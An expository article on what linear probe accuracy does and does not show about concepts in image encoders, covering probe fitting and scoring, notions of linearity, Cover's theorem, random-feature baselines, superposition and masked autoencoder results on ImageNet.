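# What linear probing accuracy shows about concepts in image models

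## What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression model that researchers train on the internal vectors of a neural network while the network itself stays fixed. In image models, these vectors represent a picture or part of one, and the probe predicts a property of the picture, such as the kind of object in it, the object's position, or the type of cell on a microscope slide. Accurate predictions on new images are not enough to show that the model has learned the concept or that it represents the concept linearly, although people commonly draw the first conclusion and often the second as well.

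Linear probing of image networks goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* by Alain and Bengio (2016), who attached a separate linear classifier to each of many layers in object-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers placed throughout a machine, which take readings without changing it. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the probes' error on held-out ImageNet photographs fell at almost every block and ended at 31 per cent. ImageNet contains about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces a similar idea in language research to two groups who trained classifiers on word vectors in 2015.

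### Encoders, tokens and masked autoencoders

An encoder is the part of an image model that turns an image into vectors. The probe receives a vector, called an embedding, that represents the whole image or part of it. An embedding is a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers, and a single number may not mean anything on its own.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, the type of encoder that masked autoencoders use. It cuts an image of H × W pixels into square patches of P × P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224 × 224 photograph with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The model turns each patch into a vector with one linear map, adds a second vector that marks the patch's place in the image, and passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes information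 between patches, so each patch's vector, called its patch token, comes to carry information about the rest of the image as well. The sequence also contains a class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch and serves as a summary of the whole image in the original design. All tokens in a model have the same length, which is 768 numbers in the Base size, 1,024 in Large and 1,280 in Huge.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) trains such an encoder without labels. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide a random 75 per cent of the patches, 147 out of 196, and give the encoder only the other 49. A second, smaller network, the decoder, receives the encoder's output for the visible patches and placeholder vectors for the hidden ones, and predicts the missing pixels. The training loss is the mean squared difference between predicted and true pixel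 values over the hidden patches. Hiding a high share of the patches matters because neighbouring patches of a photograph resemble each other, and a model could fill a few gaps by continuing nearby lines and textures. After training, researchers discard the decoder and run the encoder on complete images.

This loss does not depend on labels for object classes or cell types, and it does not require the encoder to arrange them linearly. The networks that Alain and Bengio first probed were different. An object-recognition network ends in a linear classifier, so training pushes its last layer towards classes that a flat boundary can divide. A masked autoencoder's encoder instead feeds a decoder of several transformer layers, which can use information that a linear classifier cannot. The class token also has no assigned role in the reconstruction. He et al. add a dummy class token to the input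 to fit the standard design, and report that averaging the patch tokens works about as well for classification.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

The researcher first freezes the encoder, runs every labelled image through it and stores the resulting vectors. Freezing keeps the encoder's weights from adapting to the labels, as they would in fine-tuning. The vectors can come from intermediate layers as well as the last one. In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2024) probed two masked autoencoders for microscopy at layers 16 and 33. They chose these layers because probes for one of their tasks scored highest there, so the score on that task is the best of several attempts.

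The encoder produces a token for every patch, but the probe needs one vector per image, so the tokens have to be pooled. Pooling can mean keeping only the class token or averaging the patch tokens. Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, joined the class token and the patch average end to end for two of their encoders, which doubles the length of the vector, and used the class token alone for the others. Microscopy studies can average over much more than one image. Donhauser and colleagues divide six-channel crops of 256 × 256 pixels into patches of 8 × 8 pixels, which gives 1,024 patch tokens per crop. They average these tokens without the class token, and then average again over the 36 crops of one well, a small chamber of cells that all received the same treatment. Their probe classifies wells, so its score provides little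 direct information about single cells.

Pooling can change the result. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, predicted the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes from the embeddings of DINOv3, another encoder that learns without labels. With the same encoder and images, replacing the class token with the average patch token raised the score for the small animals from 0.87 to 0.91 and lowered the score for the larger people from 0.89 to 0.77. Pooling also complicates comparisons between layers. For ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image before fitting the probe, so the probe received 3 numbers at the input and 2,048 after the last block. Some of the improvement with depth may come from the probe receiving more numbers.

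The third step is to fit the probe. Write e for the embedding, d for its length and K for the number of classes. A classifier computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

s = We + b,  pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here W is a K × d table of weights and b is a list of K offsets. Fitting means choosing W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the sum of −log p over the training images, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct class. This problem is convex, so it has no inferior local minima. The probe scores class k above class j wherever (wₖ − wⱼ)·e + (bₖ − bⱼ) > 0, so the boundary between any two classes is flat. For 1,000 classes and embeddings of length 1,024, the probe has 1,025,000 adjustable numbers. That is far fewer than the roughly 300 million in a Large vision transformer, but still enough to fit a good deal of noise.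 Many researchers rescale each coordinate of the embedding before fitting. As He and colleagues note, this keeps the probe linear, because W and b can absorb the rescaling afterwards.

For a continuous quantity y, such as a position, the usual choice is ridge regression, which minimises

Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − Weᵢ − b‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The solution has a closed form, so the method is fast enough that Dosovitskiy and colleagues also used it for classes, with a target of 1 for the correct class and −1 for every other. If the useful coordinates of an embedding vary little from image to image, the probe needs large weights to use them, and a fixed λ limits how well it can do so. Kutluozen and colleagues found that a fixed penalty understated how well a probe could perform on an untrained network, and so overstated the benefit of training.

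The last step is to score the probe on held-out images, which were not used to fit it. A model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce even random labels on its training images, so training accuracy by itself means little. The held-out images also should not share irrelevant features with the training images. For example, microscopy images from the same experimental run share small differences in staining, lighting and handling, known as batch effects, that are unrelated to the biology under study. Donhauser and colleagues therefore took their training and test images from separate experiments in every task except the one in which the probe had to name the experiment.

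The most common score for classes is top-1 accuracy, the share of held-out images for which the probe's most probable class is the correct one. It is misleading when some classes are much larger than others. One of the data sets of Ammeling and colleagues contains 44,880 dividing cells and 27,965 lookalikes, so a rule that labels every cell "dividing" is right in 61.6 per cent of cases. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. The same rule gets every dividing cell right and every lookalike wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent. The best linear probe in the comparison reached 76 per cent.

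The chance level is the score of a guess that ignores the image. For balanced accuracy over K classes it is 1/K, however uneven the classes are. Donhauser and colleagues obtained 94.6 per cent when the probe had to tell apart five gene knockouts, where chance is 20 per cent. For 39 groups of related genes they obtained 32.1 per cent, which is more than 12 times the chance level of 2.6 per cent. Chance is a low bar, because a probe on an encoder with random weights usually exceeds it.

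For continuous quantities the score is R², computed on held-out images:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

ŷᵢ is the prediction for image i, and ȳ is the average of the true values. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0, the counterpart of chance, for predicting the average every time, and it has no lower limit. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe on scenes in one drawing style and applied it to another, R² fell as low as −58.8, mainly because the embeddings had a different scale in the second style. The correlation between predicted and true positions stayed clearly positive, because correlation is unaffected by errors of scale and offset. Reported "decoding performance" can mean either R² or correlation, even though they can differ this much.

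### Three meanings of "linear"

The expectation that networks represent concepts linearly comes largely from word vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". This example concerns differences between vectors, whereas a probe's accuracy measures how well a boundary separates groups of vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects, and that studies often move from one to another without notice.

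Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish three versions for image encoders. For a concept with two values, such as small and big, e(small, r) and e(big, r) are the embeddings of two images that differ only in that concept, and r stands for everything else, including shape, colour, background and style.

- Linear separability: there are a weight vector w and an offset b such that w·e + b is positive for every big object and negative for every small one, whatever r is.
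- A shared concept direction: there is one vector v such that e(big, r) − e(small, r) = α(r)v for every r. The length α(r) of the step may vary with the context and the direction may not. (The published definition lets α be any number. Requiring it to be positive keeps the direction from reversing.)
- Additive composition: e(big, r) − e(small, r) = v for every r, with the same length each time. If all concepts behave like this, an embedding is a sum with one vector per concept, e = μ + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ, where μ is a constant.

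Additive composition implies a shared direction, because it is the special case in which α(r) always equals 1. Separability implies neither additive composition nor a shared direction, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose an encoder gives each image two numbers, and the only objects are cubes and spheres. The table gives three possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Cube, small → big | Sphere, small → big | Steps from small to big |
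|---|---|---|---|
| Separable only | (−1, −2) → (1, 2) | (−1, 2) → (1, −2) | (2, 4) and (2, −4) |
| Shared direction | (−1, −2) → (1, −2) | (−1, 2) → (3, 2) | (2, 0) and (4, 0) |
| Additive | (−1, −2) → (1, −2) | (−1, 2) → (1, 2) | (2, 0) and (2, 0) |

In all three arrangements, the first number is negative for small objects and positive for big ones, so a probe that uses only its sign scores 100 per cent. In the top row, cubes and spheres grow in different directions. The cosine of the angle between the two steps is −0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Adding the cube's step to the small sphere gives (1, 6), while the big sphere lies at (1, −2). The probe still classifies the result as big, although it is 8 units from the big sphere. Someone who edited embeddings by adding a "size" vector in this way would get the correct probe reading but a point that corresponds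 to no image in the set.

Concepts can also compose additively without being linearly separable. For example, an encoder might place the small and big cube at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the small and big sphere at (5, 0) and (6, 0). Going from small to big adds (1, 0) for both shapes, so composition is perfectly additive. But the four points lie on one line in the order small, big, small, big, so no straight boundary separates small from big. This happens because shape and size share a direction. An encoder with a separate dimension for each would avoid the problem, but some overlap is unavoidable when an encoder stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

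Concepts with more than two values are a less artificial example. Lee and colleagues list studies in which language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A straight line can separate any one of these points from the others, so a linear probe could classify all seven days without error. But the direction from one day to the next changes at every step, by about 51 degrees if the days are evenly spaced, so no single direction represents "one day later".

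A concept's step v is how the embedding moves when the concept changes. Both v and a probe's weight vector w are lists of d numbers, but Yao and colleagues point out that they respond differently to a change of coordinates. If an invertible matrix A turns every embedding e into Ae, the step becomes Av, while the weights that preserve every prediction become (A⁻¹)ᵀw. For example, if v and w both equal (1, 1) and the second coordinate of every embedding is multiplied by 10, the step becomes (1, 10) and the equivalent weights become (1, 0.1). The cosine between them drops from 1 to about 0.2, though the probe makes the same predictions as before. A successful probe's weights therefore show how to predict the concept from the embedding, but finding the concept's step requires images that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible.

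### Five claims behind a high score

Belinkov observes that authors have taken good probe scores as evidence for the quality of a representation, for the "readability" or "extractability" of information in it, and sometimes for the way the model does its own job, often without defining the terms. For image encoders, the conclusions that people draw come down to five:

1. The concept is decodable from the embedding: a linear rule predicts it on new images.
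2. Training put it there, and a network with random weights would not have yielded the same result.
3. The probe relies on the concept itself and not on something that accompanies it in the data.
4. One direction carries the concept across contexts, for cubes as well as spheres.
5. The model uses the information when it performs its own task.

A probe's score directly tests only decodability, which concerns the form of the information more than its presence. An encoder computes its embedding from the image alone, so the embedding cannot contain more information about the label than the pixels did. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between form and presence by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the raw numbers in an image file. The printout holds at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. A high score means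 that the encoder has put the information into a form that a linear rule can use. A low score doesn't show whether the information is missing or arranged in some other way.

The result also applies only to the model, layer, data set and definition of the concept that were tested, as Lee and colleagues stress. They cite a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. Anyone who had used only the first labels would have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

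A single probe score cannot show how much training contributed. The natural comparison is with an untrained network that has the same architecture but random weights, probed using the same procedure. Without this control, a score of 90 per cent might be mostly due to the architecture, the number of dimensions or an easy task.

Whether a probe relies on the concept or on a correlated feature depends on the data. A linear probe on the microscopy embeddings of Donhauser and colleagues could identify which of 272 experimental batches an image came from with 87.8 per cent balanced accuracy. If a treatment had appeared in only a few of those batches, a probe for the treatment could have scored well by detecting the batch. Training and testing on separate experiments prevents this, but doesn't rule out reliance on features that accompany the treatment in every experiment. For example, some gene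 knockouts leave fewer cells in the well, so a probe could identify the knockout by how crowded the image is. Whether crowding counts as a correlate or as part of the effect depends on what the researcher meant by the concept.

The top row of the table above shows why accuracy cannot establish a common direction. More informative tests compare the steps between contexts, or train a probe in one context and apply it in another. Accuracy also doesn't show how much of the embedding the concept accounts for, since a probe can succeed on a direction along which the embeddings hardly vary. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report reverse predictivity, the share of an embedding's variance that the known factors can predict linearly.

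Probe accuracy gives the least support to the claim that the model uses the concept. Researchers train the probe separately on saved embeddings, and this training doesn't involve the encoder's own task. Belinkov's review describes an experiment with language models in which a property never varied in the training data and so could not have helped with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' vectors. Other results in the review are mixed. One study found that the layers with the best probe scores were not always the ones that mattered in fine-tuning, while another found that models behaved more consistently with a property when it was easier to extract. For a masked autoencoder, use would mean that the decoder depends on the concept when it fills in missing patches. Researchers can test this by changing the embedding along the concept's supposed direction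 and checking whether the reconstructed pixels change to match.

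## Mathematical reasons a probe can succeed or fail

### How many labellings a flat boundary can fit

A probe on long embeddings can reproduce even random training labels because, in a space with many dimensions, a flat boundary can divide a small set of points in every possible way. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out when this happens by counting labellings. Suppose that each of n points carries one of two labels, which allows 2ⁿ labellings. A probe with d weights and an intercept (the offset b) has D = d + 1 adjustable numbers. The number of labellings it can separate perfectly is

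C(n, D) = 2 × Σᵢ (n − 1 choose i),  with i running from 0 to D − 1

The formula requires the points to be in general position, meaning that no D of them lie on the same flat boundary. In a plane, no three points can lie on one line. Four such points have 16 possible labellings, and a straight line can separate 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of them.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. When a new point is added, each labelling of the n old points that a flat boundary can separate produces either one or two separable labellings of all n + 1 points. It produces two if one of its separating boundaries passes through the new point, because shifting that boundary slightly can put the point on either side. Otherwise it produces one. Forcing the boundary through a given point leaves one fewer adjustable number, so C(n, D − 1) of the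 old labellings produce two. This gives C(n + 1, D) = C(n, D) + C(n, D − 1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum above.

For an embedding of 1,024 numbers, D is 1,025, so a probe can fit every labelling of 1,025 points in general position and exactly half the labellings of 2,050 points. With 10 per cent more points (2,255), the share falls below 1 in 100,000. Cover described this as a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight. A linear regression with 1,025 adjustable numbers can likewise fit any 1,025 continuous target values exactly, so its training R² is 1 even for random targets.

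A probe trained on 1,000 labelled images with embeddings of this length would thus reach 100 per cent training accuracy for any two classes, even if the classes were assigned by coin toss. On ImageNet's 1.3 million images, a probe of this size can fit only about 2 to the power 12,000 of the 2 to the power 1,300,000 possible labellings. A perfect fit there would be remarkable, although the training score would still include some fitted noise.

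Cover's count applies only to the labels used to train the probe, not to held-out accuracy. If the labels are assigned by coin toss, the labels of new images are independent of the training set, and the probe will be right about half the time however well it fitted the training labels. Luck can still matter when the held-out set is small. With 50 held-out images and two equally common classes, the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so 60 per cent would be unremarkable. With 10,000 images the standard deviation is half a point, and 60 per cent could not plausibly be luck.

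Cover also asked how often a perfect fit to the training labels determines the prediction for a new point. He called a point ambiguous if two boundaries that fit the training labels put it on opposite sides. When all separable labellings are equally likely, the probability that a new point is ambiguous is C(n, d) / C(n, d + 1). For d = 1,024, this is about 96 per cent after 2,050 training points, 11 per cent after 10,240 and less than 0.1 per cent after 1.3 million. An unambiguous prediction can still be wrong, and with random labels it is wrong half the time.

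*Curse of dimensionality*, on the pattern-recognition site 37steps, objects that Cover's approach treats all labellings as equally probable, which never holds in practice, and calls such theory almost useless for the field. This objection matters for predicting a probe's score, but it matters less here, where the theorem is used to show that a perfect fit to a small training set is no evidence of a concept. Rotondo, Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2020) have extended Cover's count from single points to patterns with some internal structure.

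### Perfect accuracy from a feature that nobody trained

High held-out accuracy rules out pure memorisation, but it does not show that the encoder learned anything, because a fixed set of features can make a concept linearly separable without any training. The simplest example uses the four corners of a square. A straight line can fit every labelling of them except the two in which opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ, a pattern known as XOR ("exclusive or").

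Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each either dark (0) or bright (1), and the concept is whether the pixels differ. They differ at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and match at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear probe would need w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b to be positive for the differing pairs and negative for the matching ones. Adding the two conditions for differing pairs gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the two for matching pairs gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These contradict each other, so no linear probe on the pixels can classify all four images correctly.

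Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third feature moves the matching pairs to (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the differing pairs to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The rule x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½ then gives ½ for every differing pair and −½ for every matching one. It also works on new images with slightly noisy brightness values, so held-out accuracy is 100 per cent. The encoder is a fixed multiplication that would be the same for any concept.

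Like the "separable only" cubes and spheres, this arrangement has no shared concept direction. Changing the first pixel of a matching pair moves the embedding by (1, 0, 0) if both pixels were dark but by (−1, 0, −1) if both were bright.

Cover noted that his count also applies to expanded features, because a curved boundary between the original points becomes flat when the right products of their coordinates are added as features. Computing every product is impractical for real images, since a 224 × 224 colour photograph contains 150,528 values, which have about 11 billion pairwise products. A network with random weights instead computes a random selection of nonlinear combinations of these values.

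Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, proved that a sufficiently wide random layer makes two classes of inputs linearly separable with high probability if the classes lie at least some minimum distance apart. The layer applies random weights and offsets to the input and then replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) contains a similar result for two random layers.

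"Sufficiently wide" can mean too wide to build. In the first bound of Ghosal and colleagues, the width that guarantees separation at least doubles with every extra input dimension, and one 16 × 16 colour patch has 768 dimensions. Their second bound replaces the input dimension with a measure of the classes' geometric complexity, so data with a simple structure need less width. The guaranteed margin, the gap between the classes and the boundary, shrinks exponentially with the number of points, or with the number of small balls needed to cover the classes if these are infinite. A boundary with such a thin margin is hard to find from a limited number of labels, and small disturbances can push images across it.

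### When random features predict a target

In practice a probe needs only a small average error on new images, which is less demanding than perfect separation. Kutluozen and colleagues state a proposition about this case, based on the classical theory of random features. It assumes that the images come from a closed and bounded set, as images with pixel values between 0 and 1 do, and it has three further conditions:

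- The d features are independent draws from one random distribution, and each feature ψ turns an image x into a number between −K and K.
- The average of ψ(x)ψ(x′) over the random draw equals κ(x, x′), where κ is a kernel, a continuous function that measures how similar two images are.
- Each of the k factors to predict is a weighted average over all features that the distribution could produce, z(x) = E[β(ω)ψ_ω(x)]. Here ω labels the features, β gives their weights, and the root-mean-square size of the weights is at most R.

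In this proposition K and R are limits on the features and weights, not the number of classes or the R² score. The conclusion is that if

d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw, there is a linear readout of the d features that predicts the k factors with a total mean squared error of at most ε. The error is an average over the whole distribution of images, so it includes images outside any training set.

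The proof treats the d features in the network as a random sample from an enormous population of features, and the target z(x) as an average over that population. Multiplying each sampled feature by its weight β and averaging the results gives an estimate of z(x) that is correct on average. Over random draws, the expected squared error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/d. The limits on the features and weights keep it below K²R²/d for each factor, or kK²R²/d for all k factors together. By Markov's inequality, the total error therefore exceeds ε with probability at most kK²R²/(dε). Requiring this limit to be at most δ gives the bound.

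For one factor with K = 1, R = 2, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 1 × 1 × 4 / (0.05 × 0.1) = 800 features. If the factor has variance 1, an error of 0.05 corresponds to an R² score of 0.95. The embedding of a Large vision transformer has more than 800 features, so a random map of ordinary size could in principle reach this score without having learned anything about the factor.

The number of features needed depends heavily on R, which measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel. Suppose the input is a single number x, such as an object's position, and each random feature is a wave cos(ωx). The distribution of ω favours slow waves and rarely produces fast ones. If the target is one of these waves and a single draw produces it with probability p, its weight has to be 1/p and all other weights are 0, so the square of R is p × (1/p)² = 1/p. A slow wave with p = 1/4 has R = 2,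 the value used in the calculation above. For a fast wave with p = 1/1,000, the same calculation gives 200,000 features.

The bound is loose in this example, because the readout becomes perfect as soon as the right wave has been drawn once. A 90 per cent chance of drawing it requires 9 draws for the slow wave and 2,302 for the fast one. Kutluozen and colleagues point to sharper bounds under extra assumptions. But a target that changes quickly compared with the typical feature still needs many features, and there is no guarantee for a target outside the kernel's function space, because no finite R exists for it.

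Some functions that trained networks learn easily are very hard for random features. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) shows that random features need exponentially many features or exponentially large weights to approximate a single ReLU neuron, max(0, w·x + b), on Gaussian inputs, though standard training can learn it. *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features* (Sun and Gilbert, 2018) shows that random ReLU features can approximate any function in a very broad class with enough features, but have much more difficulty with functions composed of simpler ones. In its experiments, trained three-layer networks did better on such functions. Object categories are probably composed in this way, since they depend on parts, which depend on shapes and textures. Random features are therefore a more convincing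 explanation for a high score on brightness or position than for a high score on dog breeds.

Real untrained encoders also meet the conditions only approximately. The numbers in a transformer's embedding all depend on the same earlier layers, so they are not independent draws. Kutluozen and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whether a few hundred or a thousand dimensions are enough. Answering it for a given architecture and concept requires measurements on untrained networks.

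The proposition also shows only that a suitable readout exists. The readout's weights β depend on the function that the probe is supposed to find, so a researcher has to estimate them from labelled images, and the bound of 800 features doesn't specify how many labels that takes. With 500 labelled images, infinitely many readouts of 800 features in general position fit the training data exactly, and the proposition gives no way to pick a good one. Ghosal and colleagues cite a separate result for ridge regression on random features, in which the error bound falls in proportion to 1/√n with n labelled examples, provided that the number of features grows roughly as √n log n. Halving this bound takes four times as many labels. A trained encoder may reach the same score as a random one with far fewer labels, and a comparison at a single, large training size would miss this advantage.

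### Linear encodings that a linear probe cannot read

A probe can also score poorly on a concept that the encoder represents linearly. This can happen under superposition, when an encoder stores more concepts than its embedding has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) assumed that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", but Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) showed in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility. In a linear representation, the embedding is a sum e = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, where zⱼ is the strength of concept j and aⱼ is its direction. Linear accessibility also requires each concept to have a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·e is close to zᵢ. Since bᵢ·e is the sum of all the terms zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), any other active concept whose direction overlaps with the probe vector distorts the reading,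 an effect Garg and colleagues call interference.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) illustrates the consequences with three concepts in two dimensions. In a simplified version, concepts A, B and C are each either present or absent, and at most two are present at once. A adds (5, 0) to the embedding, B adds (4, 4) and C adds (0, 5).

| Concepts present | Embedding | Sum of the two numbers |
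|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| A | (5, 0) | 5 |
| C | (0, 5) | 5 |
| B | (4, 4) | 8 |
| A and B | (9, 4) | 13 |
| B and C | (4, 9) | 13 |
| A and C | (5, 5) | 10 |

B always adds exactly the same vector, so it satisfies additive composition. If only A and B existed, dividing the second number by 4 would show whether B is present, even though the directions of A and B overlap. This method fails with C because C also changes the second number. In two dimensions, the only probe vector orthogonal to both A and C is the zero vector, which cannot detect B.

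Suppose A and C never occur together in the training images. The rule "B is present if the sum exceeds 6.5" is then right on every training image and every held-out image with the same combinations, but it is always wrong on images that contain A and C without B. No straight line can classify all the combinations correctly, because the point (5, 5) lies inside the triangle formed by the three points with B, and any line that puts those three on one side puts (5, 5) there as well. If all seven combinations are equally common, the best linear probe is right in six cases out of seven.

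The embedding nevertheless determines whether B is present, because all seven embeddings differ. A nonlinear decoder can identify B every time by checking which combination matches the embedding. If B added (5, 5) instead of (4, 4), an image with B alone would have the same embedding as one with A and C, and no decoder could distinguish them.

In the original example, each concept's strength varies between 0 and 1, and the probe has to tell whether it exceeds 0.5. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that for two of the concepts, the probe fitted the combinations seen in training well but failed on the one they had withheld. For the remaining concept, it did poorly even on the combinations seen in training.

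The severity of the problem in a larger encoder depends on the number of dimensions, the number of stored concepts m and the number s that are active in one image. Interference from the s active concepts can add up, so to keep the total error below ε in every case, any two concept directions must overlap by less than about ε/s. Fitting m such directions takes on the order of s² log m dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that no arrangement can do much better, even for concepts that are simply present or absent. A nonlinear decoder needs only on the order of s log(m/s) dimensions. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the requirements at about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. These figures are rough because they omit the constant factors in the theorems. The 1,024 dimensions of a Large vision transformer would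 fall between them, but m and s are unknown for real image encoders.

The 20,000 dimensions are also a worst-case requirement, since the probes have to work for every possible combination of concepts. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) showed that if the concept directions are random, about s log m dimensions are enough for a linear readout of any one given combination to succeed with high probability. For a million concepts, ten of them active, with an error limit of 0.5 and no noise, Vompa's formula gives about 1,530 dimensions for a 99 per cent chance that all million readings stay within the limit. The construction of Garg and colleagues needs about 22,000 dimensions to cover every combination. Held-out accuracy is an average over typical images, so a probe can do well despite extensive superposition and fail mainly on unusual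 combinations.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this in simulations with known concepts. They compared linear probes with sparse coding, which searches each embedding separately for the few concept directions that together reproduce it. On withheld combinations, the linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.83. Sparse coding reached 0.92 when it learned the directions from data with up to 500 concepts, and about 0.97 when it was given the true directions. So the embeddings contained information that the linear probe could not use. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) proposes sparse coding for recovering concepts from neural networks in general.

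The evidence from real models is much weaker. On eight text-classification tasks with the language model Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8 per cent and linear probes 95.6 per cent. These tasks did not withhold any combinations of concepts, so they could not reveal the failure seen in the simulations. The experiments also did not include image encoders. Superposition could therefore cause a low probe score in an image model, but these results do not show how often it does.

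Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation. A probe for the two-pixel concept reaches 100 per cent accuracy even though the concept has no shared direction. Concept B composes additively, but no linear probe for it works for every combination.

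## Masked autoencoders on natural images

In 2021, a linear probe on the Large masked autoencoder of He and colleagues correctly classified 75.8 per cent of held-out ImageNet photographs. Chance is 0.1 per cent with 1,000 classes, so a lot of class information was linearly decodable from the encoder, which had been trained without labels. A linear probe on MoCo v3, a contrastive model of the same size, reached 77.6 per cent. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of two altered copies of a photograph together and pushes those of different photographs apart. After fine-tuning, the masked autoencoder was more accurate than MoCo v3, at 85.9 per cent compared with 84.1 per cent.

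The gap between linear probing and fine-tuning accuracy was even larger for BEiT, an earlier masked model that predicts a code for each hidden patch instead of its pixels. The Large version scored 52.1 per cent with a linear probe and 85.2 per cent after fine-tuning, which is far below MoCo v3 on the first test and slightly above it on the second.

Kaiming He and colleagues suggested that their model had "learned numerous visual concepts". They based this on its ability to fill in plausible objects and scenes when most of an image was missing, not on the probe score. They hypothesized that a rich hidden representation made this possible.

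### How design choices affect the two scores

An experiment on the decoder, which researchers discard after training, separates probing from fine-tuning most clearly. He and colleagues trained the same Large encoder with decoders of different depths, each for 800 epochs (passes through the training images), half as long as the final models.

| Transformer blocks in the decoder | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
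|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5 | 84.8 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| 4 | 71.9 | 84.9 |
| 8 | 73.5 | 84.9 |
| 12 | 73.3 | 84.4 |

"Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" attributes the effect of decoder depth on linear probing accuracy to the different features needed for predicting pixels and recognising objects. If the decoder is shallow, the encoder's last layers have to specialise in reconstruction, and the probe uses the output of those layers. A deeper decoder can handle the reconstruction instead, leaving the encoder's output more abstract. Fine-tuning can adapt the last layers to the new task, so their initial specialisation matters much less.

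Other choices also affected probe accuracy and fine-tuning accuracy differently. When the encoder received placeholder vectors for the hidden patches during training, probe accuracy fell from 73.5 to 59.6 per cent, while fine-tuning accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.2. Predicting codes instead of raw pixels raised fine-tuning accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered probe accuracy by 1.9.

"Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" describes linear probing and fine-tuning accuracy as "largely uncorrelated", which is a little too strong for the paper's own data. Across the 19 distinct settings in its ablation tables, the correlation is about 0.5, or about 0.35 without one setting that hid large blocks of the image and did badly on both tests. Probe accuracy varied by over 14 points, compared with less than 3 for fine-tuning.

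The difference between probing and fine-tuning trends may also depend on the data. Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, trained small masked autoencoders on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. When they varied the depth of the encoder and decoder, the patch size and the share of hidden patches, probing and fine-tuning accuracy followed nearly identical trends. The best decoders for probing had two to four layers, fewer than the eight that worked best on ImageNet. A low probe score can therefore accompany poor fine-tuning results, but it does not reliably predict them.

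### Why reconstruction can leave classes hard to read

Training on squared pixel error favours features that account for much of the pixel variance, whether or not they help identify objects. For example, images might differ in overall brightness, with variance 100, and in a faint texture that identifies the class, with variance 1. A linear autoencoder that can store only one number minimises its error by storing brightness, which leaves an error of 1 instead of 100. If brightness is unrelated to class, a probe on that number will perform at chance.

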